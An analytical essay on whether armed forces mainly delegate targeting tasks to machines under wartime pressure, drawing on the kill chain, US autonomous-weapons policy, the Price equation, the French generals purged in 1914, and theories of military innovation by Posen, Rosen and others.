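# Military change in peace and war, and when pressure to delegate to machines arrives

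## The claim and the terms it depends on

The study of military change concerns how armed forces alter the way they fight, through changes to their doctrine (the agreed methods they teach), organisation and weapons. Scholars have long studied the contrast between change in peacetime and in war. In peacetime, an army, navy or air force can keep a method for decades after critics have declared it obsolete, because no combat tests whether the critics are right. In a long war, the same kind of organisation, often with the same officers and rulebooks, may rework its tactics and equipment within months.

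Part of what armed forces have changed over the past century is the division of work between people and machines. Machines took over much of the aiming of guns and the detection of aircraft, and software now does some of the searching for targets. If forces change mostly under fire, it would be natural to expect them to hand work to machines mostly under fire as well. That expectation can be set out as an argument:

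1. In peacetime, a force that keeps its old methods pays little for doing so.
2. In a long war it pays quickly, and either the survivors learn what to change or the enemy destroys the units that did not.
3. Forces at war gain from speed and volume, and human review slows both.

Therefore the pressure to delegate to machines arrives mainly during war.

The first two premises concern organisations in general, so a reader could accept them without believing anything about machines. Only the third concerns machines, and it is the most open to challenge because it holds only where human checking is the slow part of the work.

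The word "mainly" also weakens the conclusion. Most forces spend far more years at peace than at war, so they could gradually hand over more tasks in total during peacetime, even if the pressure in any one month of war were much stronger. The claim is easier to test if it is about the strength of that pressure, measured by how much a force loses each month by keeping a person in a task. The conclusion also goes slightly beyond the premises, because the second premise is about long wars and the conclusion is about war in general. A short war may end before anyone has learned much from it.

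### Innovation and adaptation

An innovation is a major change in how a force fights, involving its doctrine, organisation or main weapons. An adaptation is a usually smaller change that a force makes during a war to fit the conditions it meets there. For example, a tank crew adapts when it welds a cage over its tank to keep drones off. Innovation can also happen during a war, as when an army creates a drone branch and writes new doctrine around it.

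In *Adaptation Under Fire* (2020), David Barno, a retired US general, and Nora Bensahel, a defence scholar, instead define innovation as change made in peacetime and adaptation as change made in war. Joshua Huminski, who reviewed the book for Diplomatic Courier in 2021, called this division artificial. For the present question he seems right, because if innovation is defined as peacetime change, nobody can ask whether forces innovate more in war.

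Huminski's other objection matters more for the argument. Dividing peace from war by date implies that a whole defence establishment goes to war on one day, but the American one did not during the campaigns in Iraq and Afghanistan. He quotes the line "the commanders were at war, but the acquisition programs were not". By his account of the book, soldiers and junior officers changed their methods readily, and change slowed at each level above them. So the second premise needs a qualification about who suffers from an outdated method. A patrol leader in Iraq could lose people to one, while an official running a long-term weapons programme in Washington lost very little. This evidence comes from one country's two counterinsurgency wars, and a state fighting for its survival may well behave differently.

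### From a sighting to a strike

The third premise is about the targeting process, which runs from finding a possible target to checking, approving, striking and assessing it. Armed forces also call it the kill chain. The US Department of Defense's joint targeting doctrine (2018) describes a long planning cycle that contains a shorter sequence of "dynamic" steps, suited to targets that turn up during the fighting. Sandboxx's *What is a kill chain and why it matters for modern militaries* lists six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

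For example, a drone films a vehicle under some trees, and an analyst judges that it is a truck-mounted rocket launcher and not a timber lorry (find). Staff work out its coordinates (fix). The vehicle drives off towards a village, and the drone follows (track). Officers choose a weapon, choose an aircraft or battery to deliver it, and check who else is nearby, and a commander approves or refuses the strike (target). A crew fires (engage). Another look from the air shows whether the launcher is burning, or whether the vehicle was a lorry after all (assess).

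Human review means the checks that a person makes on a proposed target before approval. In this example, most of the review happens in the fourth step, when someone checks whether the vehicle is a launcher, whether a strike would harm civilians out of proportion to the military gain, and whether this commander has the authority to order it. Some of it happens earlier, when the analyst first judges what the lorry is.

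Tempo is the rate at which a force makes and carries out decisions, for example targets struck per day. It is easy to confuse with the time that one strike takes. *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) gives an example of the latter, an American strike in Baghdad on 7 April 2003. Somebody reported seeing Saddam Hussein at about 2 p.m., a B-1 bomber changed course at 2:48, and the strike had left a crater by 3 p.m. About four fifths of the hour had passed before the bomber turned. It is unclear how much of that time went to review, since messages also have to travel and somebody has to find a free aircraft. The strike's speed did not make the report correct, and American soldiers captured Saddam alive eight months later.

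A force can raise its tempo by working on many targets at once, without hurrying any of them. If it keeps *n* reviewers on duty around the clock and each target takes *t* minutes to check, it can clear at most 1,440 × *n* / *t* targets a day. In an invented example, three reviewers who take 20 minutes per target can clear 216 a day. Suppose software generates 1,000 proposed targets a day. The force can ignore most of them, put 14 reviewers on duty, cut each check to a little over four minutes, or let the machine approve some targets by itself. Only the last two options reduce what people contribute. If the force has bombs for only 50 targets a day, 20-minute reviews don't reduce the number of strikes.

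Review therefore limits volume only when reviewers are scarcer than weapons and targets, and a force with time and money can train more reviewers. Extra staff help much less with speed. If a missile will hit a ship in 15 seconds, adding a second officer does not shorten the time the first needs to decide.

### Delegation and the degrees of human control

Delegation means giving a machine a task of sensing, choosing or acting that a person used to do. In the launcher example, software that spots the truck in the drone's video has taken over sensing, and software that ranks the truck above six other vehicles has taken over part of the choosing. Both are decision-support systems, which find, rank or recommend while a person formally decides. A missile with terminal guidance steers itself through the last kilometre without an operator's signal, so it has taken over part of the acting.

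Delegation pressure is the military or political disadvantage a force suffers if it keeps a task in human hands. A force may delegate without pressure from an enemy, to save on salaries or because a contractor offered a good product. It may also suffer a serious disadvantage and still refuse to delegate. The date on which a machine took over a task is therefore only indirect evidence of when the pressure came.

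Weapons differ in how much control they leave to a person. The most widely cited scheme for classifying them comes from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, which sorts weapons by what the operator does. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches the directive's categories to the everyday phrases.

A weapon with a person "in the loop", which the directive calls semi-autonomous, attacks only what an operator has selected. For example, an officer looks at a particular truck and approves an attack on it. A weapon with a person "on the loop" selects and attacks targets by itself while an operator watches, and the attack goes ahead unless the operator stops it. When a person is "out of the loop", the operator's part ends at activation. Someone might decide beforehand that the weapon may attack rocket launchers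 inside a certain valley until six o'clock, and the weapon then selects and attacks them by itself. The directive classes the supervised, "on the loop" weapon as autonomous too, because it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".

A person who only sets rules still exercises judgement, but earlier and about a class of cases. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) calls this a move from control to command, and compares it with how officers already give subordinates an intent, limits and a tolerance for risk, then leave them to act. American policy does not rule this out. According to the Congressional Research Service, the required "appropriate levels of human judgment" do not mean manual control, and the United States does not prohibit autonomous weapons.

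The boundaries between these terms are hard to draw in practice. Under the directive, an operator may select a "specific target group", such as one particular formation of tanks, but not a type of tank. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published by Just Security, describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. If the drones hunt them down one by one, it is hard to say whether a person selected those targets.

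Even the strictest arrangement does not guarantee that a person exercises judgement. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) draw on earlier research to argue that a formal place in the loop is not enough. The person must also understand what the system is doing, follow it as it happens, be able to step in, and answer for the result. Under time pressure, people may still give approval but exercise less judgement. An officer with four minutes per target is as formally in the loop as one with 20, but has less time to assess each target.

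The official wording is also under revision. In June 2026 the White House ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and a review every year after that (*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The department does not seem to have published an update by early October, so the definitions above are from the 2023 version.

### Four stages, and four possible dates

Militaries delegate to machines in stages. They build a system, field it, authorise its use, and rely on its output in practice. A Department of Defense directive separates the first two stages by requiring senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, unless an exemption applies. The directive defines fielding as making a weapon available for operational use or putting it into operational use.

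A force can have a weapon without having permission to use it. In September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, signed a memorandum on defences against drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, one of its principles is that delivering a system counts as a success only if operators have the permissions, training and policies to use it lawfully. A force can also withhold permission on purpose. Just Security describes the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can carry out a whole mission alone. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to make the final decision on each attack.

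Reliance is the hardest stage to put a date on, because no one formally approves it. Suppose that engineers finish the launcher-spotting software in a quiet year. Brigades receive it three years later, for exercises only. Then a border crisis breaks out, and the ministry lets operators act on the software's alerts if an analyst checks each one. Fighting starts, hundreds of alerts come in, and by the second month the analysts approve them at a glance, although the rule about checking has not changed.

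Two people can agree on every fact and still disagree about the claim because they are dating different stages of delegation. A historian working from budgets would date delegation to the quiet year, while one working from delivery records would date it to the exercises. A lawyer would date it to the crisis, and the analysts, if they were honest, would date it to the second month of the war.

The claim is most plausible for the last two stages. Weapons take years to build, so it would be unsurprising, and only a weak objection to the claim, if most building happened in peace. But if defenders of the claim dismiss peacetime building as preparation, they have to accept peacetime authorisation as evidence against it.

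### What would count for the claim, and what against

The strongest support for the claim would be a pattern of cases in which forces owned a capable system for years but kept a person in the task, and delegated it only once fighting had made keeping the person a disadvantage. The support would be stronger still if delegation followed increases in tempo within a war, and if comparable forces at peace had the same technology but did not delegate.

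Authority handed over in peace would count against the claim, especially if officers gave it up because they expected an attack. There is slight evidence of this in Directive 3000.09, which exempts supervised autonomous weapons from the senior approvals when they defend bases, ships or vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, so long as they fire at equipment and not at people. The exemption applies in peace as well as in war. Yet the directive also lets the Deputy Secretary of Defense waive the approvals "in cases of urgent military need", so the Defense Department evidently expected pressure in emergencies too. Congress now requires notice of any such waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service, so researchers may in future be able to find out when waivers were granted.

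Cases where war led commanders to take authority back from machines would be an even bigger problem for the claim. Combat exposes the faults of machines as well as the slowness of people. If an automatic defence shoots down a friendly aircraft, or the enemy learns to fool a missile's seeker, a commander may return the decision to a person. Delegation also has political drawbacks. Jungherr and colleagues surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries and found that fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular military use of AI in every one. If war regularly led militaries to return authority to people, the conclusion would fail even if all three premises were true.

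The claim could also turn out right for the wrong reason. The Congressional Research Service notes the belief that autonomous weapons would let forces operate where an enemy has cut communications. If militaries delegated to machines because jamming had cut operators off, rather than because operators were too slow, that would still be wartime delegation and would support the conclusion. But it would show that the premise about speed and volume leaves out an important cause.

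Forces that watch wars they are not fighting in are harder to classify. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that Hegseth announced a US Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 and said that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it". Much of the evidence about cheap drones comes from Ukraine, where American forces are not taking the losses. According to the Congressional Research Service, American officials have also said that competitors' choices might compel the United States to develop autonomous weapons. A force that delegates for reasons like these expects its old methods to harm it but has not yet suffered that harm, so its decision belongs with the evidence for peacetime pressure. The American case is ambiguous, though, because the United States had itself carried out air strikes on Iran earlier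 in the year.

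## Two ways competition changes armed forces: elimination and learning

Under the second premise, when a force's old methods cause it losses in a long war, either its survivors learn or the enemy destroys the units that do not. In elimination, an enemy destroys or a superior removes the weaker states, forces, units or commanders, and others take their place. This can change how armies fight even if no soldier changes his mind. In within-war learning, a force survives and changes its methods in response to combat.

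Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, applied the idea of elimination to states in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He wanted to explain why states tend to follow the balance of power without assuming that their leaders reason well. John Mearsheimer's *Reckless States and Realism* (2009) quotes Waltz as saying at a 2008 conference, "I don't like the word rationality. I'll admit it." Waltz relied on selection instead. States can and often do ignore the balance of power. But those that keep to successful practices more often rise to the top, and the others "fall by the wayside".

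Rendall (2022), in *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection*, traces this reasoning to economists of the 1950s who had come to doubt that firms could calculate how to maximise profit. One of them, Stephen Enke, compared surviving entrepreneurs to houseflies that happen to be inside a warm house on a cold night. The surviving flies need not be cleverer than the ones dying outside. Economists who reason this way can predict which business practices will become common without knowing what managers intended, and Waltz applied the same reasoning to states.

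Waltz also described socialization, in which states imitate successful ones. This is closer to learning than to elimination, although the imitator may not have fought at all. His theory depends on it because wars now rarely destroy states, so elimination is slow.

### Measuring the two processes

In 1970 George Price, who worked on the mathematics of evolution, published an equation that separates the two. In words, the change in the average of some trait equals a part due to differing survival plus a part due to change within the survivors. The biologist Steven Frank gives it in symbols in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012):

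*w̄* Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* Δ*z*)

For armed forces, *z* can stand for the share of a force's units that use a new method, and *w* for how much of the force survives, from 0 (destroyed) to 1 (intact). *w̄* is average survival, and Δ*z̄* is the change in the average share. The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is positive if forces that use the new method more also survive more. The last term, E(*w* Δ*z*), is the average change in *z* within the forces, weighted by how much of each force survives.

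Frank's later *The inductive theory of natural selection* (2014) shows that the total is exactly the sum of the two parts. The equation only accounts for the changes, so it holds whatever caused them. It doesn't require living things either. *Chemical Heredity as Group Selection at the Molecular Level* (2018) notes that Price thought selection could apply to collections of inanimate objects. However, Frank puts everything other than selection into the last term, so for an army that term would cover forgetting a good method as well as learning one.

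In an example with invented numbers, ten forces of equal size are at war. Five use a new method in all their units and five laggards do not use it at all, so the average share of units using it is 50%. If the enemy destroys one laggard, five of the remaining nine forces use the method, and the average rises to about 56%. In the equation, the covariance is 0.05 and average survival is 0.9, so the rise is 0.05 divided by 0.9, or nearly 6 percentage points. The last term is zero because no surviving force changed its share.

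Now suppose all ten survive, and every six months each laggard converts 20% of the units that still use the old method. After two years each laggard has converted about 59% of its units, and the average share across the ten forces is about 80%. This time the covariance is zero, so the whole change comes from the last term.

| Average share using the new method | Start | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months |
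|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each laggard converts 20% of its remaining units every six months | 50% | 60% | 68% | 74% | 80% |
| The enemy destroys one laggard every six months | 50% | 56% | 63% | 71% | 83% |
| Each laggard converts 2% of its remaining units every six months | 50% | 51% | 52% | 53% | 54% |

Elimination keeps up with the faster learners only if the enemy destroys four of the five laggards within two years, which would require an extraordinarily destructive war. But this result depends heavily on the assumed rate of conversion. At 2% instead of 20%, two years of learning achieve less than the loss of a single laggard. Learning is therefore the faster process only when forces are good at it.

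The example also leaves out size. Rendall points out that in economics and international politics, unlike in biology, a trait's prevalence depends on how large its carriers are. If the destroyed laggard had been three times as large as each of the other units, the new method's share of their total size would have started at about 42% and risen by 14 percentage points when the laggard was lost.

The two processes can also interfere with each other. Suppose a laggard converts 59% of its units and the enemy then destroys the whole force. Its *w* is zero, so its learning drops out of the sum. Frank makes the equivalent point that if very sick animals leave no offspring, their peculiarities do not affect the next generation.

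### Elimination inside an army

Although states rarely disappear, armies at war lose battalions, commanders and weapons all the time. Suppose some battalions attack in dense lines and lose most of their men, while others spread out and lose few. By the end of the month, a larger share of the army's infantry will be in battalions that spread out, even before any staff officer has compared the two formations. Weapons can be eliminated in a similar way. Crews abandon a gun that jams, and an air force stops using a fighter that seldom returns.

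An army replaces its losses, however, so the effect of elimination depends on the replacements as well as on the soldiers lost. If the depots teach every recruit to advance in dense lines, the replacements will undo the change.

The French army of 1914 is a case of elimination among commanders. In August its commander-in-chief, Joseph Joffre, attacked in Alsace, Lorraine and the Ardennes, and the Germans drove his troops back. By the end of the month almost the whole army was in retreat, according to The Irish Times' *Profile* of him. Joffre responded by sacking many generals.

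According to a paper from the French Ministry of Defence, the zone of the armies had about 450 posts for generals, and 162 generals were relieved in August and September 1914. Six months into the war, nearly half of the men who had held those posts at mobilisation had been dismissed, killed or wounded. The Irish Times also gives 162 dismissals but spreads them over the first five months, so the total is more certain than the dates. The catalogue summary of Rocolle's *L'hécatombe des généraux* (1980), a book on the purge, mentions 180 generals over the whole war. If the counts use the same definition, about nine in ten of the dismissals came in 1914.

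That is a very high rate of removal, but removing generals changes an army's methods only if the choice of whom to remove is related to how they fought. In the equation, this relationship is the covariance between a general's method and whether he kept his post. If Joffre had drawn the 162 names by lot, the average method among the remaining generals would have stayed roughly the same, and any change would have had to come from the men who replaced those dismissed.

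The evidence that Joffre's choices of commanders depended on how they fought is mixed. Charles Lanrezac commanded the Fifth Army until Joffre dismissed him on 3 September. The encyclopaedia 1914-1918-online gives several reasons for the dismissal. Lanrezac had "misconstrued" orders at the battles of Charleroi and Guise, he was on bad terms with Sir John French, the commander of the British force beside him, and Joffre disliked his independence. Only the first reason is about how he fought, and it is as much about obedience as tactics.

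Joffre's own explanation of the defeats gives further reason to doubt that the 162 dismissals by themselves show the French army was correcting its methods. On the morning of 24 August he wrote to the minister of war that his army corps had let him down in open country, although he had given them superior numbers. The military history site Theatrum Belli reads this as an attempt to clear himself, but he may also have believed it. In either case, a commander who thinks the plan was sound and the men were poor will replace the men. Many of the dismissals may still have been justified, since a general can be too old or too slow for any plan.

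Rendall accuses Waltz's school of assuming that whatever helps a group will also win out in the competition within it, a mistake familiar to biologists. The same mistake is easy to make about purges. Generals compete for the favour of headquarters, and a purge spares those who have it, who may be the best fighters or the most agreeable. Joffre himself stayed in command until December 1916.

In early September Joffre turned the retreat into a counter-attack and stopped the German advance at the Marne, according to his entry in 1914-1918-online. The timing alone doesn't show that the new commanders were responsible. A proper test would compare how the dismissed generals and their replacements handled similar attacks.

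The French purge also shows that the same event can fall under either process. It was elimination if we count generals, but change within a surviving army if we count states. Price later extended his equation to populations divided into groups, splitting the change within each group into selection among its members and change within those members. So when a laggard in the invented example converts a fifth of its remaining units, part of that conversion could come from sacking colonels. Better fighting after a year of war is therefore not enough, alone, to show that an army's officers learned anything.

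### What learning requires

Suppose an enemy can locate an army's headquarters by their radio transmissions and keeps shelling them. Elimination works even if nobody understands the problem. The headquarters that transmit a lot get hit, and the quiet ones survive, even if they are quiet only because their radios are broken.

Learning requires four things. The army needs a visible sign of the problem, in this case reports that headquarters are coming under fire more often than chance would explain. Somebody has to recognise that the cause is the radios rather than spies or bad luck. Somebody also needs the authority to act, because a signals captain who understands the problem cannot order generals to stop using their radios. Finally, the remedy has to spread, or the neighbouring corps will learn of the problem only after losing its own headquarters.

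Any one of these can be missing while the others are in place. The signal can fail when it is most needed, because the units that suffer worst send the fewest reports. Joffre's letter suggests how a commander can misread the signal. He had an obvious signal and the authority to replace dozens of generals, but he drew a conclusion that did not question his plan. In the American campaigns that Huminski discusses, authority was lacking.

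An organisation's ability to spread a remedy depends on how it keeps its people and passes on what they know. One suggestion, published on Fabius Maximus (2015), a blog on military affairs, is that counterinsurgents mostly "adapt" while insurgents mostly "evolve", though more tightly structured insurgent groups may behave more like counterinsurgents. In the terms used here, a loose network of cells changes mainly by elimination, as careless cells die, whereas an organisation with headquarters and a chain of command can also learn deliberately.

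The blog also quotes Dominic Johnson, a scholar of international relations, who argued in 2009 that this favours the weaker side. He reasoned that insurgents are more varied to begin with, that the stronger army kills more of them and so selects among them more harshly, and that they fight on the same ground for years while the stronger army rotates its soldiers home after short tours. The point about rotation seems strongest, because an army that sends its experienced people away has to teach the same lesson again every year. The point about harsher selection is less convincing, because heavy losses improve a group only if the better fighters survive at a higher rate and enough of them are left to carry on.

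A learning cycle runs from when an army notices a problem to when a remedy is in general use, and a war may end before an army completes one. Armies on the Western Front completed many after 1914, while other armies fought for years with few results.

Learning also favours changes whose results are easy to count. An army that changes a shell's fuse and sees duds fall from 300 to 100 per thousand knows within weeks that the new fuse is better. An army that changes how its patrols treat villagers may have to wait two years to see whether attacks decline, and by then a harvest, an election or the arrival of three new battalions could also explain the result. Even if the change in patrolling saved more lives, the fuse would be more likely to spread, because it soon produces a clear number that an officer can show to a superior who wasn't there.

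This bias matters for tempo. A staff can count each day's strikes by evening, but it may not learn for months, if ever, how many hit the wrong targets. If it improves what it can measure, it will get better at striking targets but have little evidence of what it lost by checking them less. Elimination is not biased toward what is easy to count, so an army that measures the wrong thing can lose the war even if its figures are excellent.

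### Limits of the comparison with evolution

The Price equation makes very few assumptions, so it applies to armies as well as animals. The looser comparison, that war improves armies the way predators improve gazelles, is harder to defend.

Officers try new methods because they expect them to work, whereas genetic mutations arise without regard to what an animal needs. An *Introduction* to varieties of evolutionary theory makes this point about human societies generally, where people change their practices on purpose and teach successful ones to the next generation. This makes change much quicker, since an army can try ten ideas on a training ground without any soldiers dying. But deliberate change can also reduce variety, because officers who attended the same staff college may all expect the same method to work, leaving no better one in use for selection or imitation to favour.

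A method that halves losses in spring may be a liability by autumn, once the enemy has worked out a counter to it. The equation describes a period that is already over, so a large covariance last year doesn't guarantee that the same method will save anyone this year. Whether a force learns faster than its opponent matters more than whether it learns at all.

Chance has more influence over how armies evolve than over how animals do. Bendor and Shapiro (2018), in *Historical Contingencies in the Evolution of States and Their Militaries*, argue that international politics has too few players for luck to average out. They add that militaries are so tightly integrated that a small shock can spread to the top of the organisation.

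If each laggard among the ten forces had a 20% chance of being destroyed over a war, and each user of the new method a 10% chance, independently of one another, the old method would be twice as dangerous. Yet selection would favour the new method in slightly under half of such wars. In about a third, the enemy would destroy equal numbers of each kind, and in about one in six it would destroy more of the forces using the new method. With 500 battalions of each kind, selection would favour the new method almost every time. This is a reason to expect elimination to work better among battalions than among states, but the argument about integration limits it, because battalions in one army often follow the same orders, and a single bad order can destroy good and bad ones together.

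Survival also often depends on things other than method. Rendall quotes John Setear, who asked whether Switzerland and Sweden conducted their foreign policies so much better than Belgium and Norway in the Second World War that only Belgium and Norway deserved a German invasion. Geography is the more obvious explanation. Size and allies also protect states, and a large country with a strong ally can fight badly for years and survive. The second premise therefore leaves out the possibility that a force neither learns nor is destroyed.

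Waltz answered the objection that states seldom die by arguing that their fortunes still rise and fall, as those of large firms do even when few go bankrupt. Rendall calls this a good reply but notes that it changes what selection favors. Sweden, Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands dropped out of great-power competition and survived, while stronger states collapsed. If the winners are the states that rise to the top, fitness means expected influence, and part of a state's influence is how many others copy it.

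When rivals copy a method, it can succeed even if its first user does not. Rendall's example is nationalism, which helped Napoleonic France conquer half of Europe. Germany took it up, and a unified, nationalistic Germany then eclipsed France. Someone who judged nationalism in 1815 by who had won would have thought it a failure.

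## Why armed services change slowly in peacetime

Napoleon's enemies copied French nationalism after French armies had beaten them in battle. An armed force at peace has no comparable evidence about its own methods or a rival's, and most explanations of slow peacetime change begin with this lack of evidence.

Ten years into a peace, an army's tank officers might tell its cavalry generals that horses are obsolete, and the generals might reply that tanks break down and run out of fuel. A month of fighting would partly settle the argument. Exercises would settle less of it, because an umpire has to decide how many tanks a field gun stops, which is one of the points in dispute.

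Fighting one war does not always test a service's preparations for another. Haelig (2017), in *Contemporary American Military Innovation*, points out that the United States spent 16 years fighting insurgents while it developed its main weapons for a war against another great power. Of the $183.9 billion the Defense Department requested for acquisition in 2017, $72.7 billion was for major programmes, most of them intended for a great-power war. An aircraft's success against insurgents does not show whether it can survive modern air defences.

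Without a test, officers also disagree about what a good result would look like. Battleships have more armour and fire heavier shells than aircraft carriers, but carriers can sink targets from farther away, so which ship a navy rates higher depends on the measure it uses. *The Origins of Victory* (Krepinevich, 2023) describes battleship officers, bomber crews and other established communities defending the old measures of merit. In the 1920s Hugh Trenchard, who founded Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF), held that bombing could break an enemy's will to fight, but nobody could check this in peacetime.

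Money and careers depend on whether a service adopts a new weapon, which takes funds from an old one and devalues what the old weapon's experts have spent 20 years learning. According to Allan Mallinson, writing in The Spectator, few RAF officers won promotion unless they embraced Trenchard's doctrine. In peacetime, promotion boards do the selecting that an enemy does in war, and after a generation most of the people judging new ideas owe their rank to the old ones.

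Commanders also want predictability. *Predicting Military Innovation* (Isaacson, Layne and Arquilla, 1999), a RAND study for the US Army, describes a school of thought in which armed forces protect their budgets, manpower and territory, and use standard procedures to limit surprises. In this view, daily business crowds out planning, and staffs look for new methods only after something has gone wrong. In a 2016 article summarised by the Niskanen Center, the political scientist Barry Posen argued that armed forces face more uncertainty than other public bodies and adopt doctrine partly to reduce it. Some of that uncertainty comes from civilian officials, who control the money and may interfere. Course notes on MIT OpenCourseWare also mention outsiders on whom a force depends but whose aims may conflict with its own. Generals have good reason to want autonomy, because controlling their own budgets,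 doctrine and promotions makes them less dependent on these people.

Armed services have reason to prefer routine. The Strategy Bridge's *The New Testament of Strategic Innovation* quotes the political scientist Stephen Rosen as saying that military organisations have difficulty changing because "they are designed not to change". Infantry, for example, can advance behind an artillery barrage only if the gunners do what they did in training.

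Armed services resist some changes more than others. Armies replaced horse-drawn carts with trucks fairly readily, because a supply column did the same job with either. The tank threatened to create a new job and a new branch to do it. The US Army's 1923 regulations assigned tanks to support advancing infantry, and the infantry opposed a separate tank corps for years. Sloan (1994), in a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, described a natural tendency to resist change "unless it is disguised as doing the same thing better". If this is right, a machine that helps gunners aim should meet less opposition than one that makes the gunners' branch unnecessary.

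### Posen and the civilians who intervene

In *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), Posen tested two theories on Britain, France and Germany between the world wars. One of them, organisation theory, covers most of the mechanism above and predicts that armed forces left to themselves will stagnate. It allows for change after a serious failure or under outside pressure.

Posen uses balance-of-power theory to explain when outsiders push for change. As a rival grows more dangerous, political leaders examine their generals' plans more closely and intervene if they dislike them. Leaders of a state without allies have more reason to do so because they can't count on anyone else's army. But politicians rarely know enough to design a new way of fighting, so they need what Posen calls mavericks, officers with unconventional ideas who will work with civilians against the preferences of their own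 service. In his account, threat is necessary for innovation but not sufficient, because leaders may misjudge the danger, find no maverick, or back a bad one.

The two theories lead to the same predictions for quiet years but different ones as danger grows. Posen counts British air defence and the German blitzkrieg as successful innovations, and the French doctrine associated with the Maginot Line as a failure.

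Britain fits this pattern best. The RAF preferred bombers, but as Germany rearmed, the government came to support a defence built on fighters and radar. It had an officer, Air Marshal Hugh Dowding, who doubted the bomber doctrine.

France is harder for balance-of-power theory to explain. It shared a border with Germany, yet its army kept to the "methodical battle", a slow and centrally controlled advance in step with the artillery. Organisation theory explains the army's stagnation, but not why alarmed politicians failed to end it. Part of the reason may be that France expected help from allies, above all Britain. Elizabeth Kier, a political scientist who studies military culture, argues that French politicians did intervene, but were thinking about power at home. Many on the left distrusted a professional army, and in 1928 France cut conscription to one year. Officers believed that one-year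 conscripts could manage only a slow, defensive battle, so they planned for one. Isaacson and colleagues think cultural explanations like this have a weak record, but the French case at least shows that civilian intervention does not always push an army to innovate.

In the German case, Posen gives weight to Hitler's support for the advocates of armoured warfare. But the German army had worked out much of its doctrine of mobile warfare in the 1920s, before Hitler came to power, when it was so weak that it was thinking mainly of defence. Hitler's influence may explain how quickly Germany built armoured divisions and what it used them for, but not where the ideas came from. Posen's evidence is not well suited to settling this, since he inferred each country's doctrine largely from how it organised and deployed its forces and did not cite its field manuals.

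Defeat in 1918 is another possible explanation for later military innovation. As organisation theory would suggest, Germany innovated after losing the war and France stagnated after winning it. But Britain also won, and it still built a new air defence.

### Rosen's reply

In *Winning the Next War* (1991), Rosen argued that armed services can reform themselves without civilians forcing them to. Most of his evidence is American and runs from 1905 to 1960, but he also includes the British tank of the First World War. He called an innovation major only if it forces one of a service's main combat arms to change how it operates and to give up or downgrade some of its traditional missions, so better shells do not qualify.

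The process he describes begins when a respected senior officer concludes that the next war will be different. The officer has to work out a new "theory of victory", an account of how the service will win and which tasks will matter most. He then needs people who can carry out those tasks, but ambitious young officers will avoid a speciality that never leads to high command, and those who choose it anyway will retire in the middle ranks and take their knowledge with them. So the officer uses his standing to open a promotion path. The early specialists rise along it, command units, and eventually sit on the boards that choose the next generals or admirals.

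Change within a service takes about a generation, because a lieutenant who takes up a new speciality at 25 may be close to 50 before he can shape the whole service. *Winning the Next War* puts more weight on this internal change than on civilian orders, defeat or technology alone. A review on the publisher's page adds that innovation was no harder when money was short than when it was plentiful, and owed little to better intelligence about the enemy.

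The same review reports Rosen's counterintuitive finding that innovation seems easier in peacetime than in war. He accepts that war brings faster feedback, and quicker promotion because officers are killed or dismissed. But he argues that the fog of war and urgent combat needs hold back major innovation.

The most obvious obstacle to change during a war is lack of time. A promotion path that takes 20 years can't be completed in a four-year war, and a commander who pulls a division out of the line to retrain it leaves a gap for the enemy. Information is also poor, since people reporting on a failed attack may blame the shells, the weather or the neighbouring regiment.

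Wartime staffs may also measure the wrong thing. Suppose a navy must bring food across an ocean past enemy submarines. One month it sends its escorts out to hunt the submarines and sinks four, but loses 30 cargo ships. The next month it keeps the escorts beside the convoys and sinks only two submarines, but loses only ten cargo ships. A staff that counts submarines sunk will conclude that hunting works twice as well, although the navy lost three times as much food that month. More combat of the same kind will not correct the mistake. Somebody has to notice that the aim is to deliver food. As Haelig says in discussing Rosen, planners cannot judge a new method's success unless they understand the strategic goal it serves.

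If Rosen is right, comparing slow change in peacetime with fast change in wartime mixes two different kinds of change. The changes that armies make within weeks in wartime are mostly adaptations. Replacing one main task with another takes longer, and peace offers more time to do it. Small Wars Journal has since cited Ukraine's rapid drone production to challenge this view of how long such a change takes.

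Rosen's comparison has a problem, though, because the United States fought major wars in only about eight of the years from 1905 to 1960, leaving about 47 without one. Even if a year of war had produced five times as many major innovations as a year of peace, peacetime would still have produced slightly more in total. The fact that most of the listed American innovations happened in peacetime is therefore weak evidence that wartime innovation is difficult, although Rosen's reasons for thinking so do not depend on such a count.

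Rosen's categories also overlap in long, small wars. Haelig reports that 1,752 American officers died in the Afghan and Iraq campaigns between October 2001 and December 2014, including deaths outside combat. That is about 130 a year, too few to disrupt the promotion system as Rosen expected a war to do. Meanwhile, the US Air Force created two career fields for drone operations and offered incentives to pilots who moved to unmanned aircraft. This looks like Rosen's peacetime method, even though the country considered itself at war.

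### Rivalry between services

Posen credits civilians with driving military change, and Rosen credits factions inside a service. A third explanation is competition between services for missions and money. Some scholars expect this rivalry to drive change better than competition within a service, because an admiral cannot end an air force general's career.

In *The politics of innovative military doctrine*, Cote (1996) tested all three explanations on two of the US Navy's submarine-launched nuclear missiles, Polaris and Trident II. They make a good comparison because both appeared when national leaders feared that a Soviet attack could destroy the Air Force's nuclear weapons on land, and both offered a better alternative to the bombers and land-based missiles of the time. However, only Polaris led to a change in nuclear doctrine.

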